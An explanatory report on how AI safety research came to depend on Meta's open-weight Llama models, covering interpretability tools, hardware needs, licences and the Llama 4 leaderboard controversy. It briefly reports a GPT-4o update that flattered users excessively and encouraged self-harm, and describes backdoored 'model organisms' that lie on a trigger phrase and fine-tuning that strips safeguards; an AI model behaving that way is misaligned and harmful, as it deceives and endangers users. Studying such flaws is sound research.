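# Meta's retreat from open frontier models and what it shows about supplier risk in AI safety research

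## Open-weight models and what it means to depend on one supplier

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta has developed since 2023. For about two years Meta let outsiders download its best models and run them on their own machines, and many AI safety researchers built their experiments on them. In April 2025 a new generation, Llama 4, was poorly received. Meta then set up a new laboratory, and in April 2026 it released its most capable model at the time, which nobody outside the company could download. It published downloadable models again in August and October 2026, though not its most capable ones. The episode is a test of what a research field loses when it has built on one company's models and the company changes its policy.

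### What weights are, and which safety work needs them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model further. On disk, a model with 8 billion parameters is a set of files holding those numbers, plus a short program for running them.

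An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters outsiders can download and run, even if the licence restricts how they use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, distinguishes such models from open-source software, which usually comes with a permissive licence. It notes that Llama's licences restrict what users may do, and that Meta supplies the code for running the models but not for training them. The report also ranks models by how much access their developers give. The most closed are kept within the company. Others are available through an app, or through an API, which lets users' own programs send requests to the model. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which means continuing its training on their own examples. Models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 4 and the Chinese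 company DeepSeek's R1, are more open still, and the most open are those whose developers publish weights, data and training code without restrictions.

A model's place on that scale limits what a scientist can learn from it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that open weights let outsiders check a developer's claims about a finished model, but that nobody can repeat the training without the datasets and the training code. A safety researcher with a copy of Llama can study what the model does and how it does it, but has much less evidence about why training made it that way.

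Several kinds of safety work are impossible or nearly impossible without a model's weights. When a model reads a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations are the closest thing to a record of how the model computes its answer. An API returns only the answer, sometimes with the probabilities of its tokens. A researcher with the weights can also record the activations and alter them mid-run to see what changes.

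A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect something, such as deception. They collect cases in which the model lies and cases in which it answers honestly, record the activations *h* at one layer, and fit a list of numbers *w* and an offset *b* so that σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), a value between 0 and 1, is near 1 for the lies and near 0 for the honest answers. The trained probe takes almost no compute to run on new text, but it is specific to the layer and model it was trained on. Llama 3.1 produces 4,096 activations per token at each layer in its 8-billion-parameter version and 8,192 in its 70-billion version, so a probe for the smaller model has the wrong length for the larger one. Even when the lengths match, two models from separate training runs generally encode the same information differently.

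Sparse autoencoders tie a researcher even more closely to one model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to split one model's activations into more interpretable features. It turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *f*, in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds *h* from *f*. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the entries in *f*. If this works, each non-zero entry corresponds to something a person can name, such as legal language or a mistake in code. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a November 2024 workshop held by Mozilla and Columbia University, singles out Gemma Scope, a published set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, as a release that could benefit safety research in the long term. Gemma Scope is of no direct use on Llama, and researchers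 who want the same tool for another model have to train it again.

Safety researchers also use "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. These are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as answering dishonestly whenever a certain phrase appears, so that researchers can test whether their methods find it. Researchers can also make a model organism by fine-tuning through a company's API, but then they cannot look inside it, and they lose it when the company stops serving it.

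The last kind of work is rerunning an old experiment on the same model. A downloaded model has no retirement date, but a supplier can withdraw a hosted one at short notice. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) studied how students write instructions for OpenAI's code-writing model, Codex. Halfway through the study, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw Codex within a week. After public protest, the company postponed the withdrawal until early 2024, which allowed the study to continue. The researchers recommended open models for future work, while conceding that these might perform worse and would need expensive hardware. Notice periods have since become more regular, but they are still short. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI gives six months for generally available models, Anthropic gives 60 days, and preview models can disappear after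 two weeks.

The case that open weights help safety research is strong, and most people who write about the risks of open models accept it. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) adds that access to weights lets researchers mount stronger attacks on a model than they could from outside, and so test its safeguards harder. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers). Its release made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier.

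Two problems weaken, or at least limit, the case for using open models in safety research. First, open models are behind. The second *Singapore Consensus* on research priorities for AI safety (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, so a danger that appears only in the strongest systems may not show up in any model whose weights outsiders can examine. Second, open models can be misused. The fine-tuning that makes a model organism can also remove a model's safeguards, and a developer cannot undo a release. The risk of misuse bears on whether a company should publish a given model, but it does not reduce the value of the weights to researchers.

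### How much memory a model needs

Holding a copy of the weights is of little use without a machine that can run them, and for most laboratories the limit is the memory of their graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. The rule is simple:

memory for the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers usually publish weights as 16-bit (2-byte) numbers, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB and one with 70 billion takes 140 GB. Rounding each weight to 8 or 4 bits halves or quarters the size but reduces accuracy somewhat. It also shifts the activations slightly, which matters to anyone who studies them. The sizes below for the three versions of Llama 3.1 come from the technical blog Collabnix. The last column applies a planning estimate of roughly 40 GB per billion parameters for full training, from NAIRR, the US programme that provides computing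 to academic researchers.

| Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | 320 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB | 2,800 GB |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB | 16,200 GB |

The figures for running a model cover only the weights. *How Much GPU Memory Do You Need to Serve an LLM?* (2026) explains that a running model also stores intermediate results, which grow with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. An 8-billion-parameter model still fits on a single good consumer card with 24 GB, and two data-centre cards of 80 GB each will hold a 70-billion-parameter model with about 20 GB to spare. Training needs far more memory because the machine must also keep gradients and the optimiser's running averages, so researchers who make model organisms often leave the original weights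 unchanged and train only a small add-on.

All of this assumes that the model uses everything it holds in memory, as a dense model does for every token. In Llama 3.1, the dense example in *Understanding Activation Memory in Mixture of Experts Models* (Denneman, 2026), each layer has one feed-forward network (a block of weights that does much of the layer's computation), and every token passes through it. A mixture-of-experts model has several such networks in each layer, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token uses are called active, but the others must stay in memory because the next token may need them. *Mixture-of-Experts (MoE)* (Wolfe) describes Mixtral 8x7B, a model by the French company Mistral that has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. It has about 47 billion parameters but needs about as much computation as a dense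 model with 14 billion. By the memory rule, its weights need 94 GB at 16 bits, against 28 GB for the dense model.

Large mixture-of-experts models suit a company serving millions of users, whose main expense is computation per token, but they suit a small laboratory poorly. A supplier that switches to them from dense models can make its new models too large for a university group's hardware, even while publishing every weight.

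### Four ways a supplier's decisions can reach a researcher

Supplier risk is the chance that a supplier's own decisions take away something its users depend on. For a researcher who uses open-weight models, the risk can involve the weights already published, future models, the companies that host the models, and the licence.

Existing models are the safest of these. Tse and colleagues describe release as "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Casper and colleagues make the same point with two OpenAI models. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version without giving users a choice. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. A supplier can still stop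 distributing the files, though. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers publish open weights, can also take their copies down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a real obstacle for casual users. A laboratory therefore risks losing a model unless it has saved its own copy. The same is true of derivatives, which are models that Hugging Face records as fine-tuned or adapted from an existing one.

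The supplier has complete control over future models, and one open release does not oblige it to make another. Any harm to research comes gradually. The old model works as well as it did on the day of its release, but the systems people use become less like it over time, so findings about it apply to them less and less.

Many researchers rent access to open models from hosting companies instead of downloading them, so they still depend on a supplier, which open weights were supposed to prevent. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) used one commercial host to measure how consistently eight open models identified the structure of written prompts. The study ran from 30 May to 11 June 2026, and on 15 July the host withdrew four of the eight models. When Sarkar checked on 17 August, ten of the fifteen models named in the study were gone, and nobody could run it again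 as specified. Part of the analysis survived because he had saved 293 raw outputs.

The models' developers caused none of this. One of the withdrawn models, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, needs 24 GB by the memory rule. A reader with the hardware could run it at home, but would not know whether it matched what the host had served, which Sarkar himself could not verify. A supplier can shut down a hosting service only if it runs one, but it can influence other hosts indirectly. Hosts have little reason to keep old models running once customers lose interest, and customers lose interest sooner when no successor is coming.

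On paper, licence terms give a supplier its broadest power. It can add conditions to each new version and forbid uses that are technically easy. The terms a researcher accepted with an older version normally still apply to that version, unless the licence reserves a right to change them. Meta's best-known licence change favoured users. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta allowed developers for the first time to use the models' outputs to improve other models. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison welcomed the change and remarked that researchers had mostly been ignoring the old restriction. Such restrictions probably constrain a government institute or a company with a legal department more than a university group.

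### What harmful dependence would look like

If relying on Llama did real damage, there should be three kinds of evidence. The most obvious would be studies that researchers abandoned or cut short because a model was no longer available, as nearly happened with Codex. These should be rare, since Meta cannot recall weights, and most likely among groups that rented access from a host. A subtler sign would be safety papers in 2026 that still tested their methods on Llama models from 2024, for want of a replacement, with the methods later failing on newer systems. The third would be groups spending months building new probes, sparse autoencoders and model organisms before they could return to their original question. Such migration is common in ordinary software. According to *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (2026), changes in upstream models and in access policy push the projects that reuse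 them to migrate.

If the dependence was harmless, researchers would still use Llama's older models in new papers, but as a familiar baseline alongside models from other companies. They would have switched models between projects with little comment, and tools for studying the new models would have appeared soon after their release.

Some of the easiest evidence to gather fits both accounts. A fall in Llama's share of downloads could mean that Meta's change of policy drove users away, or that they easily switched to something better and might have done so even if Meta had kept publishing its best models. Continued use of an old Llama model could be a sign of lock-in, or of researchers wanting to keep one variable constant. How long a group took to switch, what it had to rebuild, and whether its findings held on the new model would be better evidence, but this is harder to get.

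## 2023 to early 2025: how Llama became a standard model in safety research

How much Meta's change of policy could harm safety researchers depended on how many of them used Llama and whether they had alternatives. The supply looked dependable between February 2023 and December 2024, when Meta released six versions of Llama, never more than nine months apart.

### Six versions in under two years

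Meta announced the first Llama on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It published the code for running the model under an open-source licence but gave out the weights only on application, for non-commercial use. Academics and people in government, civil society and industrial research laboratories could apply, and Meta decided case by case. The model was worth applying for because it performed well for its size. By Meta's own figures, the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on most language benchmarks. By the memory rule, the smaller model's weights take 26 GB, while GPT-3's would take 350 GB. OpenAI had never published the GPT-3 weights.

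Meta controlled access for one week. On 3 March somebody put the weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and a link on the message board 4chan spread through AI forums. Copies soon appeared on Hugging Face, which removed them after Meta asked on 6 March. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub, the code-sharing site, a copyright complaint about a script that fetched Llama from a mirror, and GitHub took it down the next day. These removals did not affect the copies people had already downloaded. Meta's failed effort is about as close as anyone has come to testing whether a developer can recall weights once they are out.

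The first Llama was a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to answer questions. Outsiders made their own chat versions. A Stanford group fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model into Alpaca at modest cost, and another group made Vicuna by training Llama on conversations that chatbot users had shared.

Llama 2 followed on 18 July 2023, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The architecture barely changed, and Meta trained it on 40% more text. More importantly for safety research, Meta now published a chat version of each base model, with elaborate safety training. Annotators wrote prompts, compared two answers to each, and labelled safety separately. Meta used more than 1.4 million of its own comparisons, together with some outside datasets, to train two reward models, which predict how a person would rate an answer. One scored helpfulness and the other safety, and Meta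 then trained the chat model to score well on both.

Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters. It was trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, up from 2 trillion for Llama 2. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview that the 8-billion version was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2. If so, a researcher with one consumer graphics card could now study a model nearly as good as one that had needed 140 GB of memory nine months earlier. Llama 3.1, released on 23 July 2024, came in the same two sizes plus one of 405 billion parameters, and could take in far more text at once. Llama 3.2, in September, added models of 1, 3, 11 and 90 billion parameters. Llama 3.3, in December, came only in a 70-billion size.

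| Version | Release | Parameters (billions) | Weights at 16 bits | Context length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | 14 to 130 GB | 2,048 |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | 14 to 140 GB | 4,096 |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8, 70 | 16 to 140 GB | 8,192 |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | 16 to 810 GB | 128,000 |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1, 3, 11, 90 | 2 to 180 GB | 128,000 |
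| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70 | 140 GB | 128,000 |

### What the licences allowed

With Llama 2, Meta opened the models to people outside research and allowed some commercial use. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes the Llama licence as relatively permissive, letting users, within some limits, download the models, use them commercially for free, choose where to host them, and fine-tune them. Meta's acceptable use policy lists forbidden purposes. With Llama 3.1, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other models.

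Meta called this open source, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term for software, disagreed. Its definition for AI, which Foster quotes, requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, so a policy that forbids some purposes does not meet it. Critics call it "open washing" when a company claims the label but meets only part of the definition.

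The dispute mattered less to safety researchers than to businesses and campaigners. Researchers mainly need to study and modify the model, and the licence allowed both, though Meta did not release the training data. Safety researchers did have reason to read the use policy closely, because they sometimes make a model misbehave on purpose. No version of the licence committed Meta to releasing another model. Zuckerberg argued publicly for open models in 2024, but he presented openness as a strategy, which Meta was free to change.

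### Why researchers chose these models

From Llama 2 to Llama 3.2, Meta supplied both base models and their chat versions, which let researchers study the effects of chat training. The chat version starts as a copy of the base model, so if the two respond differently to the same prompt, the later training is the cause. Because both have the same layers and produce activations of the same length, researchers can look for the layer where they begin to differ. Researchers still use these pairs. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of why models miscount the letters in a word, uses base and chat pairs of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, along with equivalent pairs from Qwen (the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba) and Google's Gemma.

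The models were also dense, which saved memory and made them easier to study. Each layer of a dense model has a single feed-forward network, so researchers can record what it does in one place. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tool trained on one expert gets no input when a token goes to another.

The smaller Llama models suited ordinary laboratories. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* used a single 48 GB GPU for all its models, the largest of which has 9 billion parameters. Because the Llama 3 models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, a researcher could also find an effect in a small model and then check whether it held in one many times larger, without changing supplier.

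Researchers also chose Llama because it was convenient. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (2024), a benchmark of methods for catching unsafe output while a model is still generating it, covers five open models and three of OpenAI's GPT models. The open models had to be representative and small enough to fit in the memory of a standard GPU. The researchers included the first Llama because researchers and developers used it widely "due to its easy accessibility and availability". They also included Llama 2 and Vicuna, so at least three of the five open models came from Meta or descended from one that did. By April 2024, Llama's popularity was itself a reason to pick it, since results on a widely used model are easier to compare with other people's.

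Little of this was unique to Llama. Alibaba published its Qwen1.5 chat models in eight sizes, from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, compared with three for Llama 2. Google published Gemma in base and chat versions. But Llama had started earlier and, for most of the second half of 2024, had the strongest model that outsiders could download. Once researchers had written code and tools for Llama, they had another reason to keep using it.

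### A set of sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, October 2024) is the clearest example of a tool that ties its users to one Llama model. It is a set of sparse autoencoders covering all of Llama 3.1 8B. The team, from Fudan University and two other institutes in Shanghai, wanted to save other researchers from having to train their own, and hoped the set would become a common basis for comparing findings.

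The team trained autoencoders at four positions in each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers. The first three were the output of the attention block, which moves information between tokens; the output of the feed-forward network; and the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds to and passes on. At the fourth, they trained transcoders, which learn to predict the feed-forward network's output from its input. At each position in every layer, they trained one autoencoder with about 32,000 features and another with about 128,000, for a total of 256.

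An ordinary sparse autoencoder keeps its list of features short by penalising large entries. He and colleagues used a more direct method, which keeps the *K* largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

*f* = TopK(ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)), *ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Here *h* is the activation vector, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, *f* is the list of features and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Training only has to bring *ĥ* close to *h*. The team wanted *K* to be 50, but starting there left some features idle for half the training run. They instead started with *K* at 4,096, the length of *h*, and lowered it to 50 over the first tenth of training. The finished autoencoders use a fixed threshold instead of a fixed count, so about 50 features are active on average and the number can vary with the text.

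They measured quality on 50 million tokens that the autoencoders had not seen. One measure is the share of the activation that the reconstruction recovers, 1 − ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / ‖*h*‖². Another is how much worse the model predicts the next token when *ĥ* replaces *h*. At the three layers where the team compared methods, their autoencoders with 50 active features did as well as or better than ordinary ones with about 150.

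It is harder to measure whether the features mean anything to a person. For 768 features, half of them from ordinary autoencoders, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the 20 passages that activated each one most, and had it describe the pattern and grade its clarity from 1 to 5. Features from the new method and from ordinary autoencoders scored about the same. When the team checked a subset by hand, they found no pattern in about one feature in ten. These checks use only the strongest activations, so a feature that looks clean might still respond weakly to unrelated text. Larger autoencoders found finer distinctions. For example, a feature for historical movements in the smaller version had a neighbour in the larger one that responded only to Brexit.

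The team had trained its autoencoders on the base model, but most safety questions concern chat models. To test whether the autoencoders also worked on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the team ran about 4,000 real chat histories through it and applied the 64 residual-stream autoencoders without retraining. Only the two at the last layer did noticeably worse. Replacing layer 15's activations with their reconstruction raised prediction error by 0.162 in the base model and by 0.090 in the chat model. The team warns against reading the smaller number as a better fit, because predicting chat text may simply be less sensitive to small errors. The test supports the narrower conclusion that a researcher could use one set of autoencoders on both models.

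Google's Gemma Scope, a similar public set, came out before Llama Scope. It covers every layer of two Gemma 2 models at the same four positions, in some cases with up to a million features. Anthropic had used up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI up to 16 million for GPT-4, but each covered a single layer of a model that outsiders could not run. Llama Scope was distinctive because He and colleagues had trained it on public text, so others could in principle repeat the work.

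Two years after Llama Scope, at least one group still trained its own autoencoders for an old Llama model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), which examines how safety behaviour and the language of a prompt become entangled inside a model, compares the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers used the ready-made Gemma Scope for Gemma, but trained a new autoencoder for each layer of the other two models, 32 for Llama and 28 for Qwen. Keeping the method uniform may have been part of the reason.

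### Shared access to the 405-billion-parameter model

Ready-made autoencoders help only people who can run the model, and almost no university group could run Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights take up 810 GB. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) introduced the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to get around this problem. NDIF, which has funding from the US National Science Foundation, runs large open models and lets researchers experiment on their internals remotely.

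They first checked how far interpretability research had fallen behind. They selected the 184 papers that ran experiments on the internals of open-weight language models from the 411 references in a 2024 survey article, and noted the largest model in each. Even among papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, when several open models scored 70% or more. The typical published model was 2.7 times the size of the typical studied model in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times the size in 2024. Since better models were free to download, the team concluded that engineering and hardware were probably holding researchers back.

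Their software, NNsight, lets a researcher write an experiment in ordinary Python, as if the model were running on their own computer. Before running anything, NNsight collects the operations into an "intervention graph", which lists the activations to read from the model, the computations to run on them, and where to write the results back into the model. The graph cannot contain loops, so an experiment cannot change a step of the model using a value that depends on that change. NNsight then sends the graph as a small file to the service, which already has the model loaded across many GPUs. The service runs the model with the changes inserted and returns only what the researcher asked to keep.

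One of the team's worked examples runs such an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. When a sentence stops just before naming the city where the Louvre is, the model completes it with "Paris". The researcher runs a second sentence about the Colosseum, copies the activation at the word "Colosseum" from an early layer, and pastes it over the one at "Louvre". The model then completes the first sentence with "Rome". Researchers use this technique, called activation patching, to find where in a network a piece of information is represented. A safety researcher can use it to look for where a model represents that a request is harmful, or that its own answer is false.

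Speed tests used OPT, an older family of open models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. On a researcher's own machine, loading time grew roughly in line with model size, while on the shared service it was negligible. Sending the experiment over the network added a fairly constant delay. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, the shared service was faster at activation patching than a dedicated computing node. It was also faster than Petals, a volunteer network that spreads a model over many people's computers, because Petals has to send activations to the researcher and back whenever an experiment changes them.

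NDIF removed the hardware barrier, but researchers now depended on both NDIF and Meta. The NDIF team published its code so that others could set up their own service. To uphold developers' terms, NDIF serves a model only to people its developer has authorised, which it checks through Hugging Face, where developers control access to their own models. A researcher with no copy of Llama 3.1 405B therefore depends on Meta keeping the model's Hugging Face page open. NDIF could not provide access to closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues noted that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could offer the same kind of access without releasing their weights, and encouraged them to do so.

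### A study that did not depend on Llama

Some of the best-known safety work of the period used Llama but did not depend on it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They concluded that in each model a single direction in the activations governs whether it refuses a request. Five of the models were Llama 2 or Llama 3, four were Qwen, two were Gemma, and two were Yi models from the Chinese company 01.AI.

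That spread is a large part of why the result persuaded people. A finding from five Llama models alone might reflect something in Meta's training, but the Qwen and Yi models came from other companies and had a different kind of safety training. If Meta had never published Llama, the study would have lost its 70-billion-parameter cases, but its main claim would still have rested on eight models from three families. Less visibly, Arditi and colleagues also relied on Llama Guard 2, a classifier Meta had trained to detect harmful content, to judge the answers of every model, even those from other companies. Anyone who wants to repeat the measurement exactly needs that classifier, whichever models they test.

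Later work has complicated this finding. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 categories, including those made for safety reasons, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each category has its own direction, and the directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to the rest. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that a single direction had looked sufficient because the categories share a core set of features, with other features shaping the style of each kind of refusal.

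### Had researchers standardised on Llama?

Nobody seems to have published a count of the models that safety papers use, so the common claim that safety researchers had standardised on Llama before 2025 rests on examples. These are weak evidence, because anyone who looks for studies on Llama will find plenty, as they would for Gemma or Qwen.

The mix of models within individual studies is a little more informative, because it shows what each group considered a reasonable selection. *Safetywashing* (2024), which examined whether AI safety benchmarks really measure progress on safety, evaluated 26 chat models, of which five were Llama, eight were Qwen and 13 came from six other families. In Arditi and colleagues' study, Llama was the largest group by one model. Llama was a regular member of both comparisons, with no special position.

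Interpretability researchers also kept using models much older or smaller than Llama 3. One 2024 study of how models choose between a learned fact and a contradicting statement in the prompt used GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Pythia 6.9B, which belongs to a family designed for research. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) reran the experiments on both and added Llama 3.1 8B to see whether the findings extended to a newer model. The NDIF survey also suggests that researchers kept using older or smaller models, at least for the period it covers. It recorded sizes and scores but not families, and most of its papers probably predate Llama 3.1 because they came from the references of a 2024 article.

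*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) measured the use of language models across science by searching the full text of 21 million articles for model names. Some names are ambiguous, since "Llama" can also be an animal and "Gemini" a constellation, and many papers mention models that they never run. Dunivin therefore trained one classifier to check that an ambiguous name meant the model and another to separate use from mention, then removed statements disclosing that a chatbot had helped with the writing. The classifier for use was right about 89% of the time on held-out passages. These steps left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that had used a language model as an instrument or an object of study.

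Llama's share of these papers depended on whether they used one model family or several. Among those that used two or more, 58.7% included Llama in 2024, its highest share. GPT models accounted for 80.9% of single-family papers in 2023, while Llama's highest share of them was 12.0%, in 2025. Dunivin treats the single-family papers as mostly applied work and the others as closer to research on AI itself. On that reading, researchers comparing models commonly included Llama, but scientists seldom chose it as their only model.

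It is unclear how far this applies to safety research. Safety papers probably resemble the multi-family group more, and GPT was never an option for work on activations, which should raise Llama's share. But the count has no safety category, and it records only model families, not which Llama version a paper used. It also doesn't record how central Llama was to the work, so a paper that used it as one of six baselines counts the same as one based on a year of building tools for it.

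*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews research in a neighbouring field, the study of what language models know about syntax. It found that Google's BERT supplied 30% of all the results in its database, and that BERT and its variants together supplied 58%. The review attributes this to BERT's early availability, its strong performance as a baseline, and its suitability for many questions, and adds that researchers are now choosing models more broadly and on better grounds. The reasons for BERT's popularity fit Llama well, but it is unknown whether Llama ever reached a comparable share in safety research. The mix of models used in the studies above suggests that it did not, or not for long.

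Llama can fairly be called a standard model if that means one that reviewers expected to see and most groups could run, but other models remained in use. Groups that already ran Qwen and Gemma alongside Llama depended little on Meta. The risk was greater for people who had built something on one particular model, as users of Llama Scope had, and greatest for those who needed the largest models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention two studies that used smaller but still capable open models, Qwen 2 72B and Yi-34B, and note that both perform worse than Llama 3.1 405B. From July 2024 until DeepSeek published the weights of its V3 model in late December, anyone who wanted to study the internals of the strongest open model had to use Meta's.

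## April 2025: Llama 4 and its reception

On 5 April 2025, four months after Llama 3.3, Meta released the first Llama models with a mixture-of-experts design. The Letter Two's *Meta Launches Llama 4 Scout and Maverick* (2025) mentions a report that Meta had postponed the release several times because the models fell short of its own benchmark targets.

### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), describes three models, two of which were available to download that day. Scout has 109 billion parameters and Maverick has 400 billion, but both use only 17 billion per token. Maverick sends each token to one expert that all tokens share and to one of 128 others. Scout has 16 experts. Both models read images as well as text, which later mattered for the licence. Meta advertised a context length of 10 million tokens for Scout, almost 80 times that of Llama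 3.1.

The third model, Behemoth, had nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta said it was still training, but claimed that it already beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Meta had also used Behemoth to help train the smaller models, a technique known as distillation. It trained Maverick both to predict the actual next token and to match the probabilities that Behemoth gave to every possible next token, changing the balance between the two goals as training went on. Outsiders can study Maverick but not Behemoth.

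Meta never released Behemoth. Lockwood writes in *Llama 4*, a short, undated note on his personal website, that Meta abandoned the model because it performed poorly. He points out that this conflicts with Meta's claims in April, so the note is weak evidence of Meta's reasons. Few laboratories could have used Behemoth anyway, since by the memory rule its weights would have taken about 4,000 GB at 16 bits, nearly five times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Mark Zuckerberg also said that people would hear about a fourth model, Llama 4 Reasoning, within a month, according to Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now*.

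### The Arena score

The figure in the announcement that drew most attention was a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard better known at the time as Chatbot Arena and now simply as Arena. A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Counting wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a rating *R* and assumes that

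P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

Arena then finds the ratings that make the votes it received most probable. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead wins about 52%. Arena can rank two models that were never compared directly by using the opponents they have in common. But the method assumes that the votes behind each rating are a fair sample.

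Maverick's score of 1417 put it second on Arena, but the model tested there was not the one Meta had published. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", and testers soon noticed that the downloadable version did worse elsewhere, even with the system prompt Meta recommended. On 8 April, Willison (2025) quoted a statement in which Arena said it was releasing more than 2,000 of the model's contests for anyone to inspect. It also said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena changed its policy and promised to test the published version.

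In the released contests, the customised experimental Maverick consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). When Arena applied "Style Control", a correction for length and formatting, the model dropped from second place to fifth. The published Maverick ranked 32nd on 12 April, behind older models such as GPT-4o (Digital Watch, *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model*).

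Meta had a partial defence. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Arena did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta told reporters that it tried many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. A careful reader could have known that the score belonged to a variant, but not that it behaved so differently from the downloadable model.

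Maverick's rank of 32nd probably makes it look worse than it was. Differences between neighbouring models were often tiny, and The Decoder noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same list. But researchers could not get the model that scored 1417. Someone who chose Maverick for an experiment because it ranked just below the best closed models would have downloaded a different model.

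### How many versions Meta tested

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested many more versions in private. They collected about 5,800 contests from Arena between January and March 2025 and identified the companies behind the anonymous models. They counted 27 models from Meta, all in March, and ten from Google over the three months. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Arena did not publish scores for variants that companies chose not to release.

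Singh and colleagues argue that this breaks the assumption of fair sampling. Suppose a company tests *N* variants, and each one's measured rating *R̂*ₖ is its true rating plus some luck from the limited number of votes. If the company publishes only the best, the leaderboard shows

*R̂*_best = max(*R̂*₁, …, *R̂*_N)

and the expected value of this maximum is higher than that of any single measurement, even if all the variants are equally good. The more variants a company tests, the more luck it can collect.

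In a test on the real leaderboard, the same small model was submitted twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

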